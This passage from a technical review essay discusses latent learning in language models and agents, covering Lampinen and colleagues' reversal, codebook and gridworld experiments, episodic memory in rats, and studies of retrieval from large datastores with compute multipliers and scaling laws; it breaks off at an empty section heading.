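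In the test with irrelevant documents, the retriever supplied nothing useful during or after training. If varied context made the model store facts more robustly, these documents should still have helped. They didn't help with the held-out reversals, and they slightly reduced accuracy on the forward facts. This is good evidence that the gain comes from the content of the retrieved text, at least for the reversal task.

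The journal version adds an experiment on how precise retrieval has to be. Lampinen and colleagues kept the dataset size fixed and retrieved more memories, and test performance fell. So a perfect retriever in this paper always includes a useful document, but test performance also depends on how many other documents it retrieves.

### Practice within a single document

The models with the low scores of 12% and 6% received the right document throughout training and testing. The researchers had removed only one kind of document from the training text. In the reversal task, these documents contained both a fact and its reversal. In the codebook task, they contained a definition and then its use in encoding a string.

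Retrieval mostly did not make up for this loss. The model with retrieval still did well on the ordinary validation tests but largely failed the latent ones, even though receiving K17's definition before an exercise with K17 seems to give a model the same practice as finding both in one document.

With retrieval alone, the model scored above zero, whereas the baseline scored zero. A blind guess would pick the right entity from 1,000 only 0.1% of the time, and the right output symbol from 128 less than 1% of the time. The model had therefore learned a little about using retrieved text.

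Why the practice has to come within one document is less certain. Part of the reason may be that the model can learn every training exercise without the retrieved text. K17's exercises use only A and B, and the model can store their codes in its weights, so it can lower its loss while ignoring the definition. The same shortcut exists when the definition and the exercise are in one document, but there the definition comes just before the exercise and there are no distractors. The model may first learn to use the definition in this easy setting and then do the same with retrieved documents.

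Lampinen and colleagues also relate their findings to the idea that learning is a form of compression. When a document introduces something and later uses it in another form, a model can predict the later part better if it uses the earlier part flexibly, so training directly rewards flexible use of context. Information stored in the weights stays more closely tied to the task and format in which the model learned it.

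Ordinary text contains many documents of this kind. A textbook defines a term and applies it on the next page, and a news story may name a company's founder in one sentence and call the company the founder's creation in another. A language model trained on such text has probably had plenty of practice, which would explain why Gemini could reverse invented facts in its input without special training. The requirement is more likely to matter for a model trained on isolated records, such as single database entries or short logs, because retrieving the right record may not help such a model much.

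Without retrieval, practice within documents wasn't enough either. The baseline model trained on the same combined documents and learned to use a definition in its input, but its closed-book accuracy on the latent tests stayed close to zero.

### Associative cues in a larger body of facts

Lampinen and colleagues also returned to the semantic structure benchmark, on which Gemini had done much better in context than after fine-tuning. For training from scratch, they enlarged it tenfold to 1,100 entities and 11,000 documents by adding nine copies of the original hierarchy. They also gave each question 64 possible answers instead of four, so that guessing would be right only 1.6% of the time.

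They made two versions, one with strong associative cues and one with weaker cues. For the second, they took the tests and the wrong answers from the same branch of the hierarchy, so a question about one kind of bird might have only bird-like answers.

With strong cues, the baseline model did fairly well even on reversals, and retrieval added little. Both models did worse when the cues were weaker, and the advantage of retrieval became clearer, though it was still much smaller than on the codebooks and the simple reversals.

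A benchmark with strong associative cues can therefore make weights seem better at latent questions, and retrieval less useful, than they really are. But someone who only wants correct answers can still benefit from correct guesses based on associations. Real text has many such cues, so closed-book models will probably fail fewer latent questions in practice than the codebook results suggest.

Lampinen and colleagues suspect that retrieval helped so little here because the dataset has no clear examples of information being introduced and then used within one document. The drop to 12% and 6% fits this explanation, as do Gemini's large gains from context on the original benchmark, since Gemini had already learned to use its input. But the Gemini experiment can't confirm the explanation, because Gemini is also a far larger model, had hundreds of articles in its input instead of a few, and chose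 from four answers. Adding documents with clear in-context examples to the enlarged benchmark would test the explanation directly.

### Generalisation across documents without retrieval

Several studies have found that models can combine information from separate training documents without retrieval, which seems to contradict the claim about latent tasks. *Taken out of context* (2023) trained models on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When prompted to answer as Latent's AI, a model could reply in German, although no training document linked Latent to German. Meinke and Evans found other effects of facts stated only in training, and Cook and colleagues showed in 2025 that models can carry out functions whose code appeared in their training data.

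Lampinen and colleagues reply that associative cues may be enough to reveal the answer in the German example, even if this takes more than one step of association. They add that performance in such studies is usually low in absolute terms. They don't claim to have found the exact boundary between what weights can and can't do, but suggest that the diversity of the training data affects it.

The first part of the reply is convincing in the chatbot example. "Latent AI" leads to "Pangolin" and "Pangolin" leads to "German", and both steps follow the order of the training sentences. Neither step requires the model to choose among many candidates.

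A codebook has no such chain. K17 is associated with every output in its definition, 40 in a full-sized codebook, and the symbol C has a code in all 4,096 codebooks, so neither cue alone identifies 77. The model has to combine the two, and in training it did so for C only when reciting the definition. This may be why simple associations are enough for the chatbot's language but not for the unused entries.

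The reply works less well for the functions that Cook and colleagues studied. Running a function on a new input requires a computation, and it is hard to see how word associations could supply the result. The low scores in such studies show that this kind of generalisation is unreliable, but they don't show that it is associative. The reply also risks being circular, because without a measure of how far apart two tasks are, one could attribute any success to associations after the fact. The version of the semantic benchmark with weaker cues avoids this, since the researchers reduced the cues before testing the models.

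## Mazes and goals never set in training

Psychologists found latent learning in rats long before anyone looked for it in neural networks. In 1929, Blodgett let rats run through a maze for several days without a reward, then put food at the end. The rats soon made far fewer errors, so they must have learned a good deal about the maze before there was any reward. Tolman developed the idea in *Cognitive maps in rats and men* (1948). In experiments of this kind, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they found in the maze. When they returned hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the place that had what they needed.

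The formal account of latent tasks also covers an *agent*, a program that chooses actions. The input x is the name of the maze and everything the agent has seen and done there. The task cue t is a goal, such as "go to the blue pyramid", and f(x, t) is the best next step. That step depends on where the agent is, not on how it got there, so what the agent learns on one path can help it on another.

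Lampinen and colleagues expect the weights to generalise in this way only for goals the agent has pursued. Suppose the agent often passes a red sphere on its way to the pyramid. It may be able to walk to the sphere once the sphere is in view, but training on the pyramid puts no pressure on the weights to store the route to the sphere.

### The hippocampus and the two learning systems

Rats may succeed at this because their brains also store single experiences, which psychologists call *episodic memory*. It depends on the hippocampus, but the evidence is mixed on whether latent learning does too. Kimble and Greene reported in 1968 that rats with hippocampal damage showed no latent learning, but in 1982 Kimble and two other colleagues reported that such rats did show it.

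Results from people are also mixed. In 2000, Myers and colleagues studied patients with amnesia caused by damage to the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. They reported that the damage disrupted one component of latent learning but spared another, which involves attention. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that episodic memory may contribute to some forms of latent learning, but perhaps not all.

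Even a clear impairment would not establish whether rats rely on memories of particular episodes. The hippocampus also seems to organise knowledge of space and link separate memories, so a rat with hippocampal damage may have lost its map of the maze rather than its record of particular trips. Evidence is growing that rats do have such records. Rosdeitcher, a science writer at Indiana University, describes a study in which rats remembered events as well as how and where they had acquired information.

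*Complementary learning systems theory* explains why a brain might need both a fast and a slow way to learn. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed it in 1995, and Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland updated it in 2016. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly from many experiences and so picks up their general structure. If it changed fast enough to store an event after one exposure, the new event would interfere with what it had already learned. The hippocampus stores events quickly and separately, then replays some of them so that the neocortex can absorb them over time. A retrieval-augmented model's weights are analogous to the neocortex, and its datastore to the hippocampus.

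The original argument was about protecting old knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues, who include McClelland, suggest a second benefit. A stored episode keeps details that were useless at the time, while slow learning may tie an experience to the task in which it occurred. A theory by Sun, Saxe and Fitzgerald, discussed in the Brain Inspired podcast episode *Optimizing Memories* (2021), proposes that the transfer to the neocortex can be optimised for generalisation. A slow system optimised this way might well discard the position of the water in one particular maze.

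### Five objects that are never a goal

To test the idea in artificial agents, Lampinen and colleagues built mazes from rooms of 3×3 floor squares, separated by walls with occasional doors. The agent can step in eight directions. It sees only the 5×5 block of squares centred on its position, although walls don't block its view.

Each maze contains 20 objects. During training, 15 of them serve as goals, and the agent passes the other five many times but never has to reach them. Those five differ from maze to maze, so the agent learns how to look for any of the objects. The latent test uses each maze's five remaining objects as goals. A second test uses the 15 trained goals with new starting points.

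The researchers trained agents in two ways. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent tries actions and receives a reward when it reaches the goal. In *imitation*, it learns to predict the next action in recorded shortest paths.

| | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | pixels | text characters |
| Training mazes | 3,072, with 7×7 rooms | 100, with 5×5 rooms |
| How often each maze appears | a few very often, most rarely | equally often |
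| Goals per episode | five in a row, in the same maze | one |
| What the oracle retrieves | saved memory states from relevant and irrelevant episodes | relevant paths only |

The reinforcement learner encounters the nth most common maze with a frequency proportional to 1/n, so the most common maze accounts for about 12% of episodes and the 100 most common for about 60%. The agent still keeps entering mazes it hardly knows. When an unfamiliar maze has five goals in a row, remembering what it passed on the way to earlier goals helps the agent find later ones, so this design gives it practice in using its memory.

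As in the text experiments, both agents also had to reproduce their input during training, so they couldn't ignore objects that never brought a reward.

Retrieval significantly raised success on the five unused objects in both versions, but success remained far below the level for trained goals, whereas retrieval had worked very well for codebooks and reversals. Agents without retrieval scored well above zero, because an agent can come across an object while exploring the maze. For these latent goals, only the difference in success between agents with and without retrieval is therefore evidence of memory. The reinforcement learner's results cover only unused objects in the most common mazes, where it had the most experience.

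### Why the new goals stay hard

Lampinen and colleagues suspect that success stays low because the agent has to turn its memories into a long sequence of actions, while a reversal requires only one fact. Small errors add up. If an agent chose the right step 97% of the time and could never recover from a mistake, it would complete a 30-step route in about 40% of attempts (0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40). A real agent can often correct a wrong turn, so the effect should be weaker.

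The content of the retrieved paths may widen the gap further, at least in the imitation version. There the oracle selects paths from the same maze in which the target object was either the goal or visible along the way. If the object was a goal in training, the oracle can supply a path that ends at it, but otherwise it can only supply one that passes within sight of it. Because the agent sees through walls, the object may have been in the next room, in which case the path shows where it is but not how to get there.

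### How much work the oracle does

Lampinen and colleagues also found it necessary to retrieve paths that began at or near the imitation agent's starting point, which makes the task much easier. Suppose a stored path runs from the north-west corner to a red sphere and passes a blue pyramid halfway. An agent that starts in the north-west corner and whose goal is the pyramid can copy the first half of the path, then turn towards the pyramid when it comes into view. An agent that starts in the south-east corner would first have to work out how to reach any part of that path, perhaps by joining pieces of several others.

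The rats' behaviour suggested to Tolman that they had a map of the maze. The imitation result is weaker evidence of anything like a map, because retracing a path up to a certain point could be enough to succeed. Some of the planning is also already built into the oracle's rule for choosing paths.

Networks can learn to combine episodes if training requires it. *Building spatial world models from sparse transitional episodic memories* (2025) presents a network that builds a model of its surroundings from a few disconnected episodes in a simulated world. The network can then find near-optimal routes between arbitrary points without further training, and it adapts quickly when the surroundings change. The gridworld agent's need for a nearby starting point therefore probably comes from a weakness in how it learned to read its memories, not from a limit on what stored episodes can provide.

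In the reinforcement-learning version, the agent couldn't reprocess its old episodes and had to use the internal memory states saved when it first experienced them. Its weights had kept changing since then, so the saved states no longer quite matched the network that read them. Lampinen and colleagues expect this mismatch to have reduced the benefit of retrieval, so the result probably understates that benefit.

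Saved states can also contain more than a record of what the agent saw. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From memories to maps*, trained a transformer on planning tasks modelled on rodent behaviour. The network stored intermediate results in its memory and used them later to make decisions. Its strategy matched neither of the standard ones, learning a value for each action or planning ahead with a model of the environment. If the gridworld agent stores intermediate results in the same way, the saved states could save it some computation, but it would have produced those results with older weights and while pursuing a different goal.

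### The number of mazes and the number of goals

The reinforcement learner also needed many mazes. When Lampinen and colleagues trained it in 100 mazes instead of 3,072, it failed to generalise well to the unused objects, even with retrieval. It also failed to do so when each training episode had only one goal, although it still did well on the trained objects.

Both changes probably removed practice in using memory. An agent that repeatedly sees the same 100 mazes can store the routes to its usual goals in its weights. With a single goal per episode, it never has to go back for something it passed earlier. The failure with single goals matches the low scores on codebooks and reversals after the researchers removed all training documents that state a fact and then use it.

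This explanation does not easily account for the imitation agent, which benefited from retrieval despite having only 100 mazes and one goal per episode. Lampinen and colleagues speculate that the difference comes from the training losses or from the way the two versions represent the maze. Another possible reason is that all of the imitation agent's retrieved paths were relevant and began nearby, so it had less to learn about using them than an agent that also receives irrelevant episodes.

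Longer inputs and larger batches don't explain the imitation agent's gain. Without retrieval, they helped little except when the basic input was only 256 tokens long. If each visible square takes up one token, 256 tokens hold about ten steps, so a longer input would have shown the agent more of each path.

### Earlier agents that looked up their past

Researchers had given agents episodic memories well before these experiments. In *Neural Episodic Control* (2017), Pritzel and colleagues built an agent that stored situations it had met, along with estimates of how much reward each action would bring. In a new situation, it estimated the reward for each action from the most similar situations in memory.

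This resembles a kNN-LM, which stores only a context and the next word. Such an entry can speed up learning, but it holds only what mattered for the task at the time. It might record that turning left was a good move on the way to the pyramid, but nothing about the sphere. A whole stored episode still includes the sphere, so it can help with a goal the agent adopts later.

Goyal et al. and Humphreys et al. published further work on retrieval in reinforcement learning in 2022. Lampinen et al. cite all three as evidence that memories of past situations can help an agent adapt to present ones. The gridworld adds a separation between goals the agent has pursued and objects it has only passed.

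### Learning which memory to recall

Outside the laboratory, an agent has no experimenter to choose its memories. In *Learning What to Recall*, Kim, Bar and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever to choose them for a *world model*, a network that predicts what an agent will see after its next action. In their tests, an agent explores a simulated environment and then returns. The world model generates video of the return trip, using the frames from the exploration as its memory.

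Simple retrieval rules, such as taking the most recent frames or those whose field of view overlaps most with the view to be predicted, often retrieve unhelpful frames here. A frame from the right spot can show mostly a wall, and a frame of the right table can date from before someone cleared it.

Kim and colleagues instead use the fact that the next frame is known during training. Let C be a set of recalled frames and s(C) the retriever's score for it, which depends only on cues available beforehand, such as time, position, appearance or sound. Let p(o | C) be the probability that the world model gives to the actual next frame o when it has C, the current view and the action as input. The target share for C is then:

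q(C) ∝ exp(s(C)) · p(o | C)

Suppose that the retriever scores two sets of frames equally, and that the next frame has a probability of 0.6 given one set and 0.2 given the other. The target shares are then 75% and 25%, and training moves the retriever towards them. At test time the next frame is unknown, so the retriever relies on its scores. Calculating the exact probability of a video frame takes a lot of computation, so Kim and colleagues estimate it from the world model's prediction error. The method comes from retrieval-augmented language models, which use the correct answer instead of the next frame.

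The retriever also learns how much weight to give each cue in a given situation. Sound, for instance, helped most on long return trips when the agent had looked around only at the start and end of its exploration. Even without extra cues, the learned retriever did better than a rule based on overlapping views when both used only time and position. In a Minecraft environment, it reduced one measure of visual error at the end of the loop by 19% compared with that rule.

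In another test, a second agent patrolled a corridor and the first could see it only now and then through a doorway. The world model had to predict where the second agent would be when the first one stepped out:

| How the system chose its memories | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Most overlapping view | 32.4% |
| Most recent | 41.9% |
| Learned, from time and position | 67.1% |
| Learned, with an added cue for sightings of the second agent | 94.6% |

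The 67.1% is the more informative of the two learned results. The added cue points to exactly the memories this test requires, and someone building a general-purpose agent wouldn't know in advance that it needed such a cue.

Kim and colleagues also compared two histories that ended with the same view of a closed refrigerator and the same action of opening it. In one, the agent had earlier put a tomato inside, and the generated video showed a tomato only in that case. The weights couldn't have supplied this detail, because it depended on what had happened during that trip. The example is therefore closer to a question about a recent fact than to a latent goal in a familiar maze.

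The learned retriever removes the need for an oracle at test time, but Kim and colleagues tested it on predicting views, not on choosing a route to a new goal. Its training also rewards only memories that help predict the next frame, which, they note, can undervalue small but important changes in a scene. An object that takes up a few pixels hardly affects the prediction error, even if the agent will have to find it later.

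## Retrieving text the model was already trained on

Retrieving text that a model was already trained on can still improve its output, which suggests that training doesn't extract everything useful from the text. A kNN-LM predicts text better when it searches its own training set, and Pythia answered more trivia questions correctly when RETAIN gave it passages from Pythia's training corpus. But a larger network, or one trained for longer, might extract more and leave less for retrieval to add.

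Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, gives three possible explanations for a gain from retrieval. The retrieved text may contain information that is new to the model, it may make information from training easier to use, or the longer input may let the model do more computation. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, and Singh and colleagues separate the first explanation from the other two by retrieving from the text they had trained their own models on.

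### Trillion-token datastores

Before 2024, most experiments used datastores of a few billion tokens, usually from Wikipedia. RETRO's was far larger, but it was private, and Borgeaud and colleagues used it only to measure how well their model predicted text. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, built a public one called MassiveDS. It holds 1.4 trillion tokens, about four fifths of them from general web pages and the rest from books, papers, code and other sources. With Llama 2 7B as the reader, they measured these accuracies:

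| Test | No retrieval | Wikipedia | MassiveDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1% | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| Natural Questions | 26.6% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | 45.8% | 48.3% | 49.3% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 36.6% | 38.5% | 39.4% |

On the first three tests, accuracy kept rising as the datastore grew, "without obvious saturation". With fewer than 100 billion stored tokens, Llama 2 7B did better on TriviaQA and Natural Questions than Llama 2 13B or Llama 3 8B did without retrieval. On MMLU and MedQA, no datastore was large enough for a smaller model to outperform a larger one.

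The reader model also has to be good enough to use the retrieved text. Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters stayed near chance on MMLU with or without retrieval, whereas OLMo models, trained on more and better text, improved with retrieval. On the two trivia sets, both families did about equally well with retrieval. Shao and colleagues suggest that models learn to extract a stated fact early in training.

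Preparing a datastore takes far less computation than training on the same text. Embedding R tokens with an encoder of M parameters takes about 2MR operations, while training a model of N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND. The encoder for MassiveDS has 177 million parameters, so embedding each token takes about 0.35 billion operations. Training a 7-billion-parameter model takes 42 billion per token, around 120 times as many. Models with retrieval therefore did better than models without it when both used the same total computation before answering any questions.

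These gains could come from new information or from easier access to information the readers had already seen, because MassiveDS overlaps to an unknown extent with their training text. Size also mattered less than content. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) discarded about four fifths of the web text and added educational material, which left 380 billion words. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reader, this smaller datastore did better on MMLU than MassiveDS and needed 4% as much working memory.

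### The same corpora for training and retrieval

Fang and colleagues assembled 13 text collections totalling about 1.2 trillion tokens. Two filtered web crawls make up 80% of the text, and the rest includes Wikipedia, scientific papers, question-and-answer forums and mathematics. They trained five models on this text, with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens per parameter, then used the same collections as the datastore. An embedding model fetched 100 documents for each question. A *reranker*, a second small model that reads the question and a document together, then ordered the documents by relevance.

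The smaller models had trained on only part of the text. The smallest had seen 147 billion tokens, so most of the datastore was new to it. To correct for this, Fang and colleagues built smaller datastores that held only as much of each collection as the model had seen. The smaller datastores did about as well as the full one on MMLU and MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

They drew the documents for these smaller datastores at random, so a model might not have been trained on some of them. For the smallest model, they therefore also built a datastore from its exact training data. Its MMLU accuracy was 48.7% without retrieval, 58.6% with its own training data and 60.6% with the full datastore. Retrieving only text the model had been trained on gave about 83% of the full datastore's gain.

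On SimpleQA, the two smallest models did worse with the smaller datastores. More than 70% of the test's answers are on Wikipedia, and the smallest model had trained on only about a third of the Wikipedia text, while the three largest had each trained on all of it at least once. Performance on obscure facts depends on whether the right article is in the datastore.

The collections also contained 14.1% of the MMLU questions and 32.0% of the MATH-500 problems. Fang and colleagues repeated both tests after removing every document that shared a run of 16 tokens with an MMLU question or 26 tokens with a MATH-500 problem. The gain from retrieval hardly changed on MMLU and shrank on MATH-500, though it remained substantial. The models had also trained on the leaked questions, so the leaks may have raised their scores without retrieval too.

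### From accuracy to a compute multiplier

A *compute multiplier* states how many times as much training a model would need to do equally well without retrieval. Fang and colleagues calculated one for each model from its MMLU scores:

| Parameters | Training compute (operations) | No retrieval | With retrieval | Compute to match without retrieval | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 5.64 × 10²¹ | 0.4873 | 0.6063 | 2.98 × 10²² | 5.28 |
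| 12.6 billion | 1.90 × 10²² | 0.6021 | 0.6943 | 1.36 × 10²³ | 7.17 |
| 23.3 billion | 7.04 × 10²² | 0.6623 | 0.7410 | 3.34 × 10²³ | 4.74 |
| 36.8 billion | 1.74 × 10²³ | 0.7107 | 0.7775 | 7.35 × 10²³ | 4.23 |
| 77.8 billion | 7.34 × 10²³ | 0.7633 | 0.8186 | 2.11 × 10²⁴ | 2.88 |

To find the compute that matches each score with retrieval, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the five scores without retrieval:

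y = 0.25 + 0.6907 / (1 + exp(−0.7968 · (log₁₀ x − log₁₀(2.48 × 10²²))))

Here x is training compute and y is accuracy. The curve starts at 0.25, the score for guessing, and levels off at 0.9407, which they take as the highest achievable score because some MMLU questions contain errors.

The smallest model's multiplier follows in four steps:

1. Set y to 0.6063, its accuracy with retrieval, and subtract 0.25. This leaves 0.3563.
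2. Divide 0.6907 by 0.3563 and subtract 1. The exponential must therefore equal 0.9385.
3. Take the negative natural logarithm, 0.0635, and divide it by 0.7968. The result, 0.080, is the distance from the middle of the curve in powers of ten, so x is 10^0.080 × 2.48 × 10²², or 2.98 × 10²².
4. Divide by the compute that the model actually used, 5.64 × 10²¹. The multiplier is 5.28.

The multiplier averages 4.86 over the five models. The gain in accuracy shrinks with every increase in model size, from 11.9 points to 5.5, but the multiplier first rises to 7.17 and then falls to 2.88. Fang and colleagues take the initial rise as a sign that retrieval works better with a better model.

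The rise may only reflect the curve's imperfect fit. At the smallest budget the curve gives an accuracy of 0.509, above the measured 0.487, and at the second it gives 0.579, below the measured 0.602. A model whose measured accuracy is below the curve gets a low multiplier, because the calculation compares a point on the curve with the compute the model actually used. Reading the compute for both accuracies off the curve avoids this mismatch. For the smallest model, 0.4873 then corresponds to 3.82 × 10²¹ operations, and the multiplier becomes 7.8. The other four multipliers become 4.9, 4.3, 4.0 and 4.0, so the multiplier no longer rises but levels off at about four. Five models are too few to show which calculation is more accurate, but the benefit at the largest size is substantial in both.

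A multiplier of five overstates the saving. As Emadi points out, it compares a model with a curve for training alone and leaves out the resources retrieval uses. By the 2MR formula, embedding 1.2 trillion tokens with the 0.6-billion-parameter encoder used here takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, which is a quarter of the smallest model's training compute but only 0.2% of the largest model's. The system also has to store the index, rerank documents for every question and process a longer input, so the saving depends on how many questions it will answer.

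### Gains in STEM and the humanities

One would expect retrieval to help most in subjects that depend on remembering facts, yet Fang and colleagues found larger gains in science and mathematics than in the humanities:

| MMLU category | Gain, smallest model (points) | Gain, largest model (points) | Average multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 12.5 | 6.5 | 6.16 |
| Humanities | 7.4 | 3.0 | 2.52 |
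| Social sciences | 11.4 | 4.5 | 3.52 |
| Other, including medicine | 15.8 | 7.6 | 9.27 |

They suggest that models may learn scientific knowledge less easily in training, and that a longer input may give the model extra processing as well as storage. Part of the difference is probably that STEM scores had more room to improve, since the smallest model scored 42% in STEM and 53% in the humanities without retrieval.

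Lyu and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern with Llama 3.1 8B. They report relative gains of 11.0% in STEM and 8.1% in the humanities, but the difference is partly due to the lower starting score in STEM. In percentage points, the gains are nearly the same, at 6.6 and 5.9.

The categories are also a poor guide to whether a question needs recall or reasoning. The ten subjects in which the smallest model gained most include medical genetics, world religions, philosophy and high-school physics. In physics, the gain was 16.9 points with the full datastore and 5.7 with the smaller one, so much of it seems to have come from text the model hadn't seen. In most of the other nine subjects, the two datastores produced about equal gains.

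Fang and colleagues also compared retrieval with doubling the model's size. They sorted the questions that the 6.4-billion-parameter model had got wrong by which of the two changes corrected the answer. Professional law and professional psychology were common in both groups, and both groups included a mix of recall and reasoning. Doubling the size changed 39.7% of all MMLU answers, while retrieval changed 28.1%. They suspect that when retrieval fails, it is more often because the model doesn't use the retrieved text than because the text misleads it.

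### Llama 3.1 8B with the same datastore

Fang and colleagues also gave their datastore to Llama 3.1 8B, a public model they hadn't trained. They combined retrieval with *self-consistency*, which means having the model answer a question several times and taking its most common answer. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Method | SimpleQA | MMLU | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
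| No retrieval | 1.5% | 71.6% | 48.7% | 30.6% |
| Self-consistency only | – | 75.3% | 55.9% | 31.4% |
| Retrieval | 65.7% | 76.6% | 56.7% | 33.2% |
| Retrieval and reranking | 74.0% | 77.7% | 56.8% | 34.8% |
| Retrieval, reranking and self-consistency | – | 81.0% | 64.3% | 36.1% |
| The same, with more varied documents | – | 82.1% | 64.4% | 36.8% |

The gain on SimpleQA is by far the largest, but it is the least informative about what the model failed to learn from its training text. Meta hasn't published that text, and the datastore's copy of Wikipedia dates from June 2025, almost a year after Llama's release. Fang and colleagues also made their own text version of the articles, because the usual versions often lose tables, lists and information boxes. With Wikipedia alone as the datastore, their version gave 69.0% on SimpleQA, compared with 55.4% and 59.1% for two widely used versions.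 If Llama trained on a version without the tables, some of the answers were never in its training text.

The other three columns help test whether retrieval helps only by adding computation. Self-consistency adds computation without adding documents. Retrieval with reranking still improved on it by 5.7 points on MMLU, 8.4 on MATH-500 and 4.7 on GPQA, so the documents contribute something that repeated attempts don't. The control is imperfect because reading a longer input is a different kind of computation from answering several times. A more direct test would use irrelevant documents as the control, as Lampinen and colleagues did in their reversal task.

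Text that is good for training isn't necessarily the best text to retrieve. In an earlier comparison of models with 8 billion parameters, a model trained on a trillion tokens of the web crawl DCLM scored 53.4% on MMLU, while one trained on the same amount of another crawl, FineWeb-Edu, scored 42.9%. When Llama 3.1 8B used the two crawls as datastores, its scores were almost equal, at 76.4% and 76.6%. A low score after training on a text is therefore weak evidence that the text lacks the needed information.

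### A scaling law with a term for retrieval

Singh and colleagues worked with much smaller models but varied more conditions. They trained models of the OLMo-2 design at six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of DCLM. Their datastores held up to 20 billion tokens from the same crawl. They built each larger datastore by adding text to a smaller one, so only the amount of text changed. They tested every combination on nine question sets.

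They summarise the results in a *scaling law*, a formula fitted to the measurements. With N for parameters, D for training tokens and R for stored tokens, all in billions, it is:

L(N, D, R) = A·N^−α + B·D^−β + L₀ − C·N^−δ · (D/10N)^−ζ · log(1 + ηR)

L is the loss, here the perplexity of the correct answer. All the other letters are constants fitted separately for each question set.

| Term | What it represents |
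|---|---|
| A·N^−α | loss due to the model's limited size, which shrinks as N grows |
| B·D^−β | loss due to limited training text, which shrinks as D grows |
| L₀ | loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text |
| the last term, with the minus sign | the reduction in loss due to retrieval |

The first three terms make up a standard law for training without retrieval. The fourth is zero when the datastore is empty, and otherwise depends on the model's size (through δ), the amount of training per parameter (through ζ) and the amount of stored text (through the logarithm).

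On SimpleQA, for example, δ is 0.814, so the factor N^−δ, with N in billions of parameters, is 1 for a model with a billion parameters and about 6.5 for one with 100 million. With equal training tokens per parameter and the same datastore, retrieval therefore reduces loss about 6.5 times as much for the smaller model. ζ is 0.388, so training on ten times as many tokens per parameter cuts the gain to about 40% of what it was. The datastore's size matters much less. With the fitted η of one million, doubling the datastore from one to two billion tokens increases the gain by only 5%.

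In the fits, retrieval helps smaller and less-trained models more on all of the nine question sets except CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, which test everyday reasoning. The law's predictions were off by 6.3% on average for combinations of model and training left out of the fit. This was only slightly better than the 7.0% error of a simpler law in which retrieval helps all models equally. The average error rose to 33% when Singh and colleagues fitted the law without the 30-million-parameter model and then predicted that model's results.

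Most of the gain comes from the first stored tokens. At the median, a datastore with one token per model parameter gave 91% of the largest gain observed, though the datastores went up to only 20 tokens per parameter. This can be consistent with the steady improvement that Shao and colleagues reported, because they plotted datastore size on a logarithmic scale, where a gain that grows with the logarithm of datastore size appears as a straight line with no sign of saturation. Under the law for SimpleQA, a thousandfold increase in stored text, from one billion tokens to a trillion, would increase the gain by only half, although this extrapolates far beyond the range of the data.

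Singh and colleagues also report how many training tokens one stored token can replace, a counterpart to the compute multiplier. This number exceeds one once a model has trained on about five tokens per parameter. It averages 5 on Natural Questions and 678 on CommonsenseQA. The CommonsenseQA figure is weak evidence of how useful retrieval is, because β is only 0.087 there, so halving the loss due to limited text would take nearly 3,000 times as much text. When more training helps so little, matching even a slight improvement from retrieval takes an enormous number of extra training tokens. Compute multipliers have the same weakness wherever the curve for training alone is nearly flat.

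### Access benefit and novelty premium

With their two kinds of datastore, one of reused training text and one of held-out text, Singh and colleagues divide the gain into two parts:

access benefit = loss without retrieval − loss with reused text

novelty premium = loss with reused text − loss with held-out text

The access benefit and the novelty premium add up to the gain from held-out text. If the loss were 3.0 without retrieval, 2.6 with reused text and 2.5 with held-out text, the access benefit would be 0.4 and the novelty premium 0.1, so reused text would provide 80% of the gain.

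For models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters, reuse kept 72–92% of the gain. The novelty premium was largest for models with little training and generally approached zero as training increased. Singh and colleagues conclude that retrieval mainly gives a model access to information that was already in its training data.

However, the share attributed to new information is probably too low, because web pages repeat each other and a held-out page may state facts that also appear in the training text. The longer a model trains, the more of those facts its training text will have covered, which could explain why the novelty premium disappears. A datastore of facts from after the training cutoff would surely show a larger premium.

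The access benefit may also include other kinds of help, because a passage that is merely on topic can make the right kind of answer more probable without giving the model access to the fact. Singh and colleagues found that many retrieved passages were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer, though some supplied a single useful detail. When asked how old one must be to buy a BB gun, a model first answered 5, then answered 18 after retrieval returned a passage with age limits for guns.

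Neither Fang and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues sorted their questions by how the training text states the answers. Some questions may depend on a fact that the text mentions once, others on a fact that is stated only in the opposite direction or spread over two documents. All of these count towards the access benefit. The results are strong evidence that training leaves much of a text unused, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from latent questions.

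### Likelihood and accuracy

Retrieval improves perplexity most in small, lightly trained models, but it improves accuracy most in larger, better-trained ones. When Singh and colleagues refitted the law using error rate instead of perplexity, both δ and ζ became negative on all six multiple-choice sets that gave stable results. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, ten times as much training per parameter reduces the gain in perplexity by about a fifth but triples the gain in accuracy.

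They used a third measure, the *Brier loss*, to find where the pattern reverses. It rescales the probabilities of the listed answers to add up to one, then measures how far they are from a perfect prediction. On five of the six sets, this measure agreed with the error rate. The reversal therefore appears as soon as the correct answer's probability is measured relative to those of the wrong answers.

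Suppose a question has two options, and a small model gives the right one a probability of 0.01 and the wrong one 0.02. A passage on the topic might triple both, to 0.03 and 0.06. Perplexity improves greatly, but the model still chooses the wrong answer. A larger model that starts with 0.10 and 0.12 might move to 0.15 and 0.11 after reading the same passage. Its perplexity improves less, but it now chooses correctly, probably because it can identify which option the passage supports and the small model can't.

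### Where the two studies disagree

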